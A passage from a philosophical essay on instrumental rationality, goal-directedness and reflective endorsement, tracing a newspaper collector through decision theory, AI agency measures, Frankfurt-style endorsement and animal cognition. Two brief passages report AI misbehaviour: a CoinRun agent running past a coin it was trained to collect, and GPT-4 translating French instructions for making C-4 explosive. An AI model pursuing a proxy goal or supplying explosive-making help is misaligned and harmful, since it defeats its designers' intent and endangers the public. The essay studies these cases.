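| Square root of that number | 0.6 × √10 ≈ 1.90 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | B |

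With the square-root function, each extra issue adds less utility than the one before, which makes her cautious. The numbers come from her preferences. If zero issues have a utility of 0 and ten have a utility of 1, her utility for five is the probability at which a chance of ten is as good to her as five for certain. That probability is 0.5 on the first function, so she would take a 0.6 chance of ten over a certain five. It is about 0.71 on the square-root function, so she would take the certain five.

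The utilities only summarise preferences Mara already has, so the theorem doesn't imply that she calculates anything. It also doesn't show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, or that outcomes with higher utility are better for her. Neither calculation depends on whether she endorses her aim. The results would be the same if she had collected newspapers since childhood, or if she wished on reflection that she could stop, as long as her preferences among the lotteries did not change.

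Research on artificial intelligence inherited this picture, but *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds no agreed definition of a rational agent in the field. "Perfect rationality" means maximising expected utility with every action. This is rarely feasible, so some researchers aim instead for "bounded optimality", which means doing as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. Both standards take the utility function as given.

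### Money pumps

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes that some philosophers justify the axioms by appealing to intuition and others by comparing them to laws of logic. Another common argument is that an agent who violates them can be exploited. Suppose Mara prefers the March issue to the April issue, April to May, and May to March. She owns the May issue, a dealer owns the other two, and she would pay a pound to swap any issue for one she prefers.

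1. She pays a pound to swap May for April.
2. She pays a pound to swap April for March.
3. She pays a pound to swap March for May.

Mara has the May issue again and is three pounds poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Critics reply that the pump only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. If Mara knows that all three trades are coming, she can see that she would accept the last one, so swapping April for March would leave her with May. She prefers April to May, so she stops at April, having paid one pound for an issue she likes better. Her preferences are still circular, but nobody has exploited her. Defenders of money pumps, such as Johan Gustafsson, have designed other series of trades that exploit agents who plan ahead. These rely on further assumptions about how a rational agent plans, which critics can also question.

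Even if a money pump worked on everyone with circular preferences, it might show only that these preferences lose people money when a dealer is around to exploit them. That would give Mara a practical reason to change her preferences, but it wouldn't explain why they are incoherent if she never meets a dealer.

### When everything is a maximiser

Another worry is that maximising utility may be too easy. Any system maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. By this standard, a falling stone maximises utility, and so does Broome's man on the windowsill, who sings until the flames reach him. If we may choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, calling something a maximiser doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

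The axioms face a version of this problem even when they apply to people. Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences look intransitive, yet they make sense. The usual solution is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that staying at home after turning down Rome differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Only the second is cowardly, and once the two are separated, his preferences are transitive.

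Filipović uses the case of Herb, who is choosing shares and cares only about his return, to show how much this solution permits. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about how the companies are paired. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are consistent too. Any circle of preferences can be redescribed this way, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

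Broome's remedy is to limit how finely we may distinguish outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may draw his distinction. But Fiat shares don't become a worse investment when Volkswagen shares are on sale too, so Herb should be indifferent between his two versions of buying Fiat.

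Broome's rule deals with Herb, but it requires us to know which preferences are rational before we can tell whether someone is consistent. A Humean denies that any single preference is irrational, so Broome's remedy turns the thin conception into a thicker one. The rule is also hard to apply. In a variant that Filipović discusses, Maurice stays at home, watches a documentary about mountains, and feels silly because he has just refused to climb one. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, Herb can ask why his own unpleasant feelings don't count.

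James Dreier tries to solve the problem without judging what people care about. He would ask Maurice about choices he could never face, such as whether Maurice would rather go mountaineering or stay at home having turned down Rome. If Maurice's answers support his distinction, he is consistent. But Herb might also have peculiar preferences about imaginary choices, and then he would count as consistent too. Filipović suggests giving up fine-grained descriptions of options and accepting that transitivity does not apply to every kind of choice. It might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays, although that difference would still need an explanation.

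Michael Smith's account avoids the trivial utility function in a different way. He holds that instrumental rationality is coherence between what an agent desires for its own sake and what she believes about the means to it. If Mara wants the complete set for its own sake and believes that a rival's withdrawal would help her get it, coherence requires her to want the rival to withdraw, even though she can do nothing about it. The connection with intention is therefore looser than in the standard requirement. Behaviour that fits some function is not enough for coherence, because the agent must also have desires and beliefs that could have failed to fit together, and a stone has neither. Smith's account gives no way to find out whether a purchasing program has them.

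Researchers measuring goals in artificial systems must also deal with the trivial function. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) mention two ways to do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. One is to penalise complicated utility functions, so that a function tailored to one system's behaviour scores badly. The other, which they adopt, is to define the utility function over the state of the world, excluding the system's own actions. A program then gets no credit for "wanting" to place exactly the bids it placed, but it may get credit for bids that bring in newspapers.

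### The possibility of error

The trivial utility function is also odd because nothing can fail to maximise it. In *The Error Condition*, Fix explains why this matters by comparing gravity with traffic law. If a piece of fruit fell faster than some formulation of the law of gravity allows, that formulation would be false. But someone who drives on the left along Route 66 breaks American traffic law without changing it. Requirements of rationality can be broken in the same way, so they apply only where error is in some sense possible.

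It is difficult to say in what sense an agent must be able to violate a principle to be subject to it. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes several readings, which Fix sets out. On the logical reading, there need only be some kind of action that would violate the principle. On a stronger reading, the agent must also be able to perform such an action. On the strongest, which Lavin finds in Korsgaard, the agent must be able to make a distinctively practical error, and not just act wrongly because of a false belief. Lavin rejects the strongest reading, partly because it rules out a perfectly rational being that always acts correctly and is still subject to the principle.

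Fix agrees that the strongest reading fails, but he thinks the problem begins when philosophers treat going wrong as a separate activity from complying. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 is wrong because she was adding; if she had been dividing, 2 would have been correct. She needs no extra capacity for adding badly. A rock has no capacities in this sense, since it can roll or shatter but can't do either well or badly. So before asking whether a program has made a mistake, we need to know what it was doing.

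The trivial function fails even the logical reading. Because we construct it to match whatever the system does, no kind of action could violate the principle of maximising it. The falling stone is therefore non-rational, in the terms of *Rationality and higher-order intentionality* (2001), and neither perfectly rational nor irrational. The man on the windowsill is irrational, and his error is practical because no false belief explains it. A good account of goals should exclude the stone and ideally allow for errors like his.

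### The intentional stance

On Daniel Dennett's view, we can legitimately treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He calls this "taking the intentional stance". Someone who has never seen the purchasing program's code can assume that it wants the newspapers and believes what the catalogue says, and so predict that it will bid on a cheap missing issue. Treating the stone this way doesn't help, because the law of gravity already gives better predictions.

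Thermostats are the awkward case. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* illustrates the basic structure of belief and desire with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this, and closes it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. Much of what Dennett writes suggests that we need no justification, in which case thermostats easily qualify as having goals. A stricter approach would be to use the intentional stance only where it brings together behaviour that has little else in common. Mara's letter to a collector, her train journey and her bid are physically very different, but all are ways of getting newspapers. A thermostat would not qualify under this approach, because it only opens and closes a switch.

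Of the mistakes a system might make by its own standard, Dennett's view accommodates false beliefs more easily than practical errors. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating stays off in a cold room, and we can describe this as a false belief about the temperature. But when we take the intentional stance, we assume that the system does what it rationally should, given its beliefs and desires. If the thermostat "believes" that the room is cold and does nothing, we conclude that it is broken or that we misread what it wants. Cherniak (1981) argues in *Minimal Rationality* that to count as an agent at all, a creature must do some of the things its beliefs and desires make appropriate, but need not do all of them, so an agent can make practical errors, provided there aren't too many.

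MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measurement. They start with a hypothesis about what a system is trying to achieve and model how agents at every level of competence would behave if they pursued it. The system's goal-directedness is how much better the best of these models predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model's predictions have an average natural log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guesses, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

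The method therefore allows for imperfect agents. When the mouse moves away from the cheese, the move counts as a lapse in pursuing a goal it still has. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this and suggest giving such behaviour a negative score. That would separate success from failure at getting cheese, but the mouse may be succeeding at avoiding it, so what counts as a mistake depends on which goal the observer chooses.

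The score also depends on what the observer treats as a decision. Suppose we describe the falling stone as choosing between up and down, with a utility function that rewards lower positions. The formula then gives it the highest possible score, even though the function concerns where the stone ends up and not its own movements. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. In their experiments in a small grid world, the score fell towards zero as behaviour became more random. It also fell when the goal was easier to reach, even for optimal behaviour, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that anything was trying to succeed.

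### Minimal rationality

Fred Dretske looked for something in the system itself that does not depend on an observer's predictions. In *Minimal rationality* (2006), he counts behaviour as minimally rational if the animal does it for reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. What an internal state represents must help explain why it produces the movement, so a state that only carries information and triggers the movement is not enough.

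In a thermostat, a drop in temperature triggers the heater, but an electrician's wiring explains why it triggers the heater and not the doorbell. Only the electrician had a reason for making that connection. A jay that once got sick from eating a poisonous butterfly, and now avoids any butterfly with the same markings, has a connection between what it sees and what it does that came from its own experience. If it avoids a harmless butterfly that looks the same, it misrepresents the butterfly, which is an error by a standard that comes from the jay's own learning.

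The jay's error is still a false belief, or something like one. To find a practical error, we would need to see an animal's means vary independently of its ends. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, thinks this can happen in animals without concepts of their reasons, because an intentional agent can try, err and try again, using different means to the same end. *Two kinds of purposive action* draws a stricter line, between actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable and actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Actions of the first kind are reasonable because of how nature shaped the animal, not because the animal itself is concerned with rationality.

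By that stricter standard, a purchasing program's good bids might show only that its designers cared about rationality. Dretske's standard is harder to apply to neural networks, because training changes a network partly according to what its internal states indicate about the inputs. This looks more like the jay's history than like wiring a thermostat, but it's unclear whether training is the network's own learning or just a more elaborate way for engineers to wire it.

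### Changing what actions do

Another approach is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent on this definition.

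Their own example is a mouse on ice, standing on the middle of three squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of reaching the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.30 chance. The experimenters could then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. If the mouse learns about either change and switches to choosing left, the likely effects of its choice help to explain what it does.

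A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, similarly. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy generally doesn't because training has stopped. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

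This criterion excludes the stone much more convincingly than prediction does, but it makes mistakes harder to account for. When the thermostat cools a cold room, it fails by its designers' standard, but the same failure to adapt means that it isn't an agent with a standard of its own. People usually adapt, so an occasional failure can count as a lapse. The formal results in *Discovering Agents* do not describe such lapses, since they assume that agents choose the best available policy once they know how the world works.

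*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and, as he expected, also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. When several reasons jointly explain an action, the definition applies to the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good.

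This version depends on what the agent believes, so it allows for errors based on false beliefs. Since it is hard to inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the end. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it kept running, so getting the coin was not, at least by itself, its reason for running. The agent failed by its designers' standard, but it made no mistake if its goal was to reach the end. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi similarly argue that language models can seem irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from the goals of their training.

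The behavioural test can also find intentions where there probably are none. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make the explosive. It seems more likely that the added sentence made the request's danger more obvious. The behavioural and belief-based versions are provably equivalent only for a system that would act optimally under every such change and that switches policy only when switching does strictly better. Such a system would show no practical errors, although on Lavin's logical reading it could still be subject to a norm against them.

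The definition also covers only the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intentions for the future. Mara's problem was that she intended to complete her set but did not intend to bid, so she had an intention she wasn't acting on. If she does nothing however the auction changes, her behaviour will not reveal that intention. With the purchasing program, an observer would need other evidence of a commitment, such as a stored plan to win the lot and a record that bidding is the only way to win it. If the program then let the sale pass without a connection fault or a change of plan, it would at least appear to have made the same kind of error as Mara.

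## Reflective endorsement, and agents that lack it

These tests for whether something has a goal don't depend on what it thinks of the goal. A mouse on ice can adapt its route to the cheese without any view about whether cheese is worth the trouble, and Mara can bid on old newspapers without any view about whether they are. Many philosophers think such cases lack something important, which they call endorsement or sometimes identification. They hold that an end is fully an agent's own only if she approves of it in the right way, though they disagree about what the right way is. Most of them were trying to explain free action or autonomy, so whether a rational agent needs endorsement is a further question.

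### Four accounts of endorsement

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. On his account, someone endorses a desire if she has a second-order volition in its favour, which means she wants that desire to be the one that moves her to act. Wanting to have the desire is not enough. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) illustrates the difference with a man who is curious about what it is like to crave heroin. He wants the craving, but he may not want it to make him take heroin.

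Frankfurt compared three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is happy to act on his craving, and if it began to fade he would try to renew it. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. He has no second-order volitions, and Frankfurt thought the same was true of small children and animals.

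In an essay on Frankfurt and moral responsibility, Greenspan corrects two common misreadings of this account. One is that an agent must want to be rid of any desire she does not endorse. When Greenspan was trying to give up smoking, she didn't mind the desire to smoke as long as she didn't act on it. The other is that endorsing a desire is enough for free will. The willing addict approves of his craving, but it would have driven him to the drug even if he had not approved, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free.

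Mara wants the newspapers, but she has never formed a preference about whether that desire should determine how she spends her weekends. She is a wanton about newspapers, though probably not about everything. She may want to act on her wish to visit her sister rather than on her wish to be left alone.

Watson bases endorsement on what an agent judges to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, although he sees nothing to be said for doing it. According to Watson, an agent's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. These values and her factual beliefs together produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. She endorses an end if she values it in this sense. Watson admits that it is partly a fiction that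 people have articulate plans of life, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

Whether Mara values her collection therefore depends on what she would say if we asked her. If she would say that the town's history is worth saving, she may already value the newspapers, even though the question has never come up. If she would say only that she wants them, then she is motivated to collect them but doesn't value them. Her answer could also depend on when we asked. Watson warns that some desires make their objects look worthwhile only while the desires last, so what Mara says on the way to an auction would be poor evidence of her values.

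Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, starts from the fact that self-conscious humans are aware of what they perceive and want, and of how these perceptions and desires incline them to believe and do things. This awareness creates what she calls "reflective distance" between impulse and action, so a person has to decide whether to follow the impulse. If she does, she takes it as a reason, which Korsgaard defines as a ground of belief or action that the agent has endorsed. An agent can endorse the wrong grounds, and Korsgaard suggests testing a ground, following Kant, by whether one could, on full reflection, will acting on it as a universal law.

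Whenever Mara decides to bid, she treats the prospect of completing her set as a reason to do so. If that counts as endorsement, she has endorsed her aim since the morning she woke up with it. But she has never stepped back and asked whether to act on the aim at all. If she did, she would probably endorse it, since there is nothing obviously wrong with everyone spending their own money on harmless collections.

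Michael Bratman explains endorsement in terms of plans. Killmister reports in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that, for Bratman, an agent endorses a desire if she has a policy of treating it, or what it is for, as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that moves her. A policy is a general intention about how to act or reason. The word "justifying" excludes people who give in to a desire only to get relief from it, such as an addict who takes a drug just to stop the craving. Mara already has policies, including her ceiling on each bid, but they are about how to collect. She would endorse collecting, in Bratman's sense, if she settled how much it should count in her life. She might decide, for example, that a rare issue is a good enough reason to miss a day's work but not to borrow money.

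### A case that divides the accounts

Mara could satisfy all four accounts by thinking for an hour and deciding that she is glad to be a collector. Killmister describes people who can't settle the matter so easily. She names her puzzle after the characters Woody Allen plays, who know that their anxieties and desires are unjustified but treat them as reasons anyway, because being neurotic is part of who they are.

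One of her examples is a woman who is afraid of flying and knows that it is far safer than the driving she happily does every day, but still goes on holiday by car. If she does this only to avoid a few hours of terror, she is like the addict who wants relief, and Bratman would say that she does not endorse her fear. But she may see the fear as an important part of her character and think that she would be untrue to herself if she ignored it. In that case she has a policy of treating the fear as a reason, even though she considers it irrational.

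Suppose that Mara eventually becomes like this. She concludes that old newspapers are worthless and that only a fool would spend money on them. But she has come to think of herself as that fool, and she would feel she was betraying herself if she stopped. The four accounts now give different results:

- **Frankfurt:** She endorses her aim, because she wants it to move her.
- **Bratman:** She endorses it if she has a policy of treating the newspapers as an end, and not just of keeping the desire quiet.
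- **Watson:** She does not value the newspapers themselves. But she does seem to value being true to herself, and that value supports bidding.
- **Korsgaard:** She takes her desire as a reason when she acts, but whenever she examines it she finds it foolish.

Killmister also discusses John Christman, who asks whether an agent would feel alienated from a desire if she knew how she came to have it. Mara may feel alienated from her desire before she learns anything about its origin, because she cannot reconcile it with her other beliefs.

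According to Killmister, the accounts conflict because they treat endorsement as one thing when it is two. An agent can take a desire or emotion to be *reasonable*, and she can take it to be *a reason for action*. To take it to be reasonable, she only has to avoid judging it irrational, unfitting or morally inappropriate by whatever standard she applies to such attitudes, even if she could not put that standard into words. A firefighter may think her fear reasonable but give it no weight when she decides whether to enter a building. Mara the self-confessed fool gives her aim weight when she decides what to do, but does not think it reasonable. When she first woke up with the aim, though, she took it to be reasonable by default, because she had no complaint against it.

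Phobias suggest that people can stay in the fool's position for a long time, since someone can know for decades that a fear is groundless and still have it. T. M. Scanlon claims, however, that a rational creature generally ceases to have an attitude when she judges that her reasons count decisively against it. Killmister replies by citing a science exhibit in which visitors drink from a fountain inside a clean, unused toilet bowl. Video footage shows that they still feel disgust while admitting that nothing about it is disgusting. The footage is weaker evidence than phobias about how long such conflicts last, because visitors spend little time at the fountain.

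Killmister concludes that people like this are more autonomous in one respect and less so in another, which seems right. So the question "Has she endorsed her end?" may not have a single answer. Anyone who thinks rational agents must endorse their ends needs to say which kind of endorsement they mean.

### The regress objection

Frankfurt relies on second-order volitions to explain which of an addict's desires are really his own. Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. The unwilling addict's craving conflicts with his desire to abstain. If he also wants to act on the desire to abstain, that adds another desire to the conflict without explaining why it is more his own than the others. He might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, which would make him a wanton at the second level. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if something gave it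 authority, so the same question arises at every level.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He wrote that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question. Watson replies that it is arbitrary to simply refuse to go above some level. If the decisive commitment has authority of its own, the levels are unnecessary, because a person could commit himself directly to a course of action. Watson thinks this is what people normally do. Someone who is deciding whether to abstain asks whether abstaining is worth it. If he concludes that it is, he will naturally want his desire to abstain to win, but that second-order desire results from his judgement and gets any authority it has from that judgement.

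In later work, Frankfurt appealed to wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted about a second-order volition if she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no inclination to change it. Satisfaction is not another desire at a higher level, so she does not have to endorse it in turn, and the regress stops. The opposite of wholeheartedness is ambivalence. As Brunero explains, Frankfurt counts a conflict as ambivalence only if it arises among a person's higher-order attitudes and she identifies with both sides. The unwilling addict is not ambivalent, because he wholeheartedly favours abstaining.

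Satisfaction can come too easily, though. Bratman points out that a depressed person may have no inclination to change anything about herself, and her apathy doesn't seem to make her desires more her own. Greenspan describes another way this can happen. She used to resolve to quit smoking, then give in when she had to finish a paper. She could have ended the struggle by deciding that she was a smoker by temperament, but she thinks this might have been self-delusion, in which she blocked out the reasons against smoking. It would have been better to put off quitting until the paper was finished and keep seeing the habit as something she could shed.

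People may also not need to be wholehearted. Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will and compared it to having contradictory beliefs, because he thought it prevents people from achieving their goals. Brunero thinks this is exaggerated. On the last day of elementary school, his son was happy about the summer and sad to be leaving his friends, and he had good reasons for both feelings. People can also succeed in careers they have mixed feelings about. Their doubts may make success less likely, but that is an empirical question, and someone who pursues a goal less effectively than she might is not incoherent for that reason.

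Bratman answers the regress by arguing that policies have authority because of how they organise a person's life over time. They connect what she does today with what she decided last year and what she plans to do next year. A policy about how much weight to give a desire helps to make these the actions of one continuing agent, which a passing second-order desire does not. If she has no conflicting policy, she does not need to endorse this one from a higher level.

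This explains why a depressed person's apathy lacks the authority to represent her standpoint, since it organises very little of her life. But organising a life may not be enough to give an attitude this authority. Watson describes people whose upbringing has left them averse to divorce even after they stop seeing any justification for staying married. If such a person made this aversion a policy, it could shape decades of her life without reflecting anything she believes. Mara the self-confessed fool might likewise organise her whole year around auctions.

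Watson avoids the regress differently. A person can disown some of her values by relying on others, but she cannot disown them all at once, because she would have no standpoint left to do it from. This is a good reason to think that her values as a whole are hers, but it doesn't follow that her judgement about what is best always reflects where she stands in a particular case. Watson later accepted this in a 1987 article, where he allowed that people sometimes fully embrace a course of action that they do not judge best, because it is fun or thrilling.

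### Having endorsed, being able to endorse, and not being alienated

Disputes about endorsement also conflate three possible requirements. An agent might need to have actually endorsed her end. She might only need to be able to endorse or reject it. Or she might only need not to be alienated from it, meaning that she doesn't experience it as something foreign that she would disown. The table applies these requirements to several agents, using Frankfurt's account of endorsement.

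| Agent | Has endorsed the end | Can endorse or reject it | Is free of alienation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara when she wakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Willing addict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unwilling addict | No | Yes | No |
| Greenspan's cat | No | No | Yes |

The cat, Rambo, sometimes comes when Greenspan calls, sometimes only moves his eyes and tail, and sometimes ignores her. She is willing to say that he decides, and even that he decides for reasons, such as wanting to be petted or to avoid having his claws clipped. But she doubts that he has any preference about which of his desires should move him. A smoker who has never thought about her smoking is a wanton about it, but unlike Rambo, she has a general capacity to reflect on her desires and control them, which she could apply to her desire to smoke.

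Requiring actual endorsement would be very demanding. Someone who gets up to make tea has usually not asked whether she wants her desire for tea to move her to act. Perhaps that desire counts as endorsed because it serves something larger that she has thought about and endorsed, such as a comfortable life. Mara's aim has no such support, because she wants the set for its own sake and had no interest in it the day before. But many ordinary enthusiasms are like this too. For example, a person can take up birdwatching without ever deciding that it is worthwhile.

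Freedom from alienation, by contrast, is too easy a condition to meet if it is the only one. A thermostat is not alienated from its setting, but only because it can't be alienated from anything. The condition is informative only for agents that could have rejected their ends, so it has to be combined with a requirement that the agent be able to endorse them.

That ability is plausibly required for moral responsibility. Greenspan proposes that responsibility involves acting freely and having a general capacity for reflective self-control. This would explain why the unthinking smoker is responsible for what she does to her health, while Rambo is not responsible for anything. Mara seems to have the capacity, although it would be of little use if whoever implanted her aim also made it impossible for her to reject it. But responsibility is different from rationality. When Rambo stays under the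 bed because the claw clippers are out, he seems to have chosen a sensible means to his end.

### Rational wantons

Frankfurt thought that a wanton can be rational. He wrote that nothing in the concept of a wanton "implies that he cannot reason" or that he cannot deliberate about how to do what he wants. He then contrasted "the rational wanton" with "other rational agents", so he evidently counted the wanton as one. Unlike those other agents, the wanton does not care whether his desires are desirable. In Frankfurt's view, this deprives him of free will and makes him less than a person.

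A wanton addict intends to buy his drug tonight. He believes that the dealer leaves at ten and that he will get there in time only if he now intends to catch the next bus. If he doesn't intend to catch it, he is means-end incoherent in the same way Mara was at the auction, and he can correct this without forming any opinion about his addiction.

Watson describes the same possibility in terms of decision theory. On the view he associates with Hume, reason only calculates expected value, whatever values the agent starts with. On the view he associates with Plato, reason also determines what has value and how much. A wanton can do all the calculating that Hume assigns to reason. Whether this makes him fully rational depends on whether Plato was right that reason also determines value. Watson denies that this disagreement is only about the word "reason", because Plato's view includes the psychological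 claim that judging something good can itself motivate people.

### Animals that act for reasons

If wantons can reason about means, real animals should provide examples. Hurley allows that animals can act intentionally without having concepts of their reasons, and adds that these reasons are the animals' own even if they work only in a particular context. She looks for flexibility, meaning that an agent that acts for reasons should change its behavior both when its end changes and when it learns that an action no longer serves its end.

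Rats' lever pressing and their approach to food respond to different changes. Rats press a lever less often when pressing stops producing food, but they keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching it prevents the food from appearing, so they do not seem to approach it as a means of getting food. Once they have learned to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach it less, yet they keep pressing a lever for it until they have encountered it again. A rat therefore seems able to choose its means sensibly and still work for something it no longer likes.

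A chimpanzee called Sheba chose rationally in one setting but not in another that was logically the same. Sarah Boysen and her colleagues offered her two dishes of candies. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the one that was left. She persistently pointed to the dish with more candies and so received fewer. The researchers then replaced the candies with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. She immediately began choosing the smaller numeral, and so got more candies. When the real candies came back, she went back to pointing to the larger number.

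Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she could not act on when she was looking at candies. She may instead have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from indicating the bigger pile. In a later experiment, the researchers put candies in one dish and a numeral in the other. If the problem were self-control, real candies next to a symbol should have been especially hard to resist, yet three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two performed at chance. Hurley takes these results to favour her interpretation, but five animals are too few to settle the matter.

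She calls limited abilities like these "islands of practical rationality", and people have them too. In a well-known test, subjects see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, and between 90 and 95 per cent of people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and their task is to catch cheats. Someone who spots a cheat this way is acting for a good reason, even if she could not apply the same reasoning to the cards.

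The possibility of error matters too. Hurley thinks it requires fairly complex control of behaviour and a function that comes from the animal's evolution and environment. She concedes that her argument is not conclusive, but doubts that adding conceptual abilities would make mistakes any easier to explain. In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with her that animals can fall between full intentional agents and creatures of mere habit, but he doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing these cases.

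Korsgaard can accept nearly all of the evidence. She allows that the more sophisticated animals respond intelligently to their surroundings and may even be aware that they find certain things desirable or frightening. But she thinks an animal perceives a world already marked out for action, with one thing to be eaten and another to be avoided. These perceptions are grounds of the animal's action in the sense that they cause it. The animal does not ask whether they also justify the action, and it does not need to, because instinct and learning have already determined how it sees things and responds to them. On this view animals act, but not for reasons they have assessed.

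Part of this dispute is about the word "reason". Hurley counts something as an agent's reason if it makes an action appropriate from the agent's perspective, while Korsgaard reserves the word for grounds that the agent has endorsed. They can agree that a rat presses a lever to get food. They still disagree about whether assessing one's grounds is a different kind of control over action or just a further increase in flexibility.

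In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) argues that animals are likely to be self-conscious if they reason about means in ways that involve individual innovation. He disagrees both with those who tie rationality to conceptual self-consciousness and with those who think animals can be rational without being self-conscious. If he is right, working out a new way to get food may require some self-awareness. But an animal could have this awareness and still never consider whether the food was worth getting.

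### Whether reflection has any special authority

Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers have greatly overestimated reflection. In a 2012 book, he argued that reflecting on a belief or desire is just another psychological process, with its own causes and faults. If an unreflective desire doesn't count as the agent's until she endorses it, it is unclear why the process that produces the endorsement should count as hers without further endorsement. The regress that troubled Frankfurt therefore threatens anyone who thinks an attitude gets its standing from reflection.

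Kornblith also appeals to psychological research on how poorly people understand their own choices. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They said they had chosen based on quality, and almost all of them denied that the position could have made a difference. If we asked Mara about her newspapers, she might similarly come up with a quick story about preserving local history and sincerely endorse her aim because of it, although she wants the newspapers only because of what someone did to her overnight.

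Korsgaard could concede that reflection is unreliable. She argues that once a person is aware of an impulse, they have to decide, well or badly, what to do about it. This explains well why people who reflect cannot avoid asking what they have reason to do. But it does not follow that their answer is better than what they would have done without reflecting, or that those who don't reflect have no reasons.

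Nomy Arpaly argues that people sometimes act more rationally when they go against their considered judgement than when they follow it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the river with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is a kind of theft, and he sets out to turn him in. But when two men ask about his companion, Huck lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak. Arpaly interprets this as a sign that Huck has come to respond to Jim as a fellow human being, though he could not have put it that way. If so, he acts for a good reason that he doesn't recognise as one. She would not say the same if he had lied merely out of squeamishness.

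Huck's case is mainly about moral worth, so an example from an article Arpaly published in 2000 shows more about rationality. Emily believes she should finish her chemistry doctorate, but she feels restless and sad. Her feelings respond to real features of the programme that make it wrong for her, given what she wants and believes. She doesn't realise this and thinks the feelings are senseless. One day she quits on impulse and thinks she is being lazy. According to Arpaly, she is more rational in leaving than she would have been in following her own judgement and staying.

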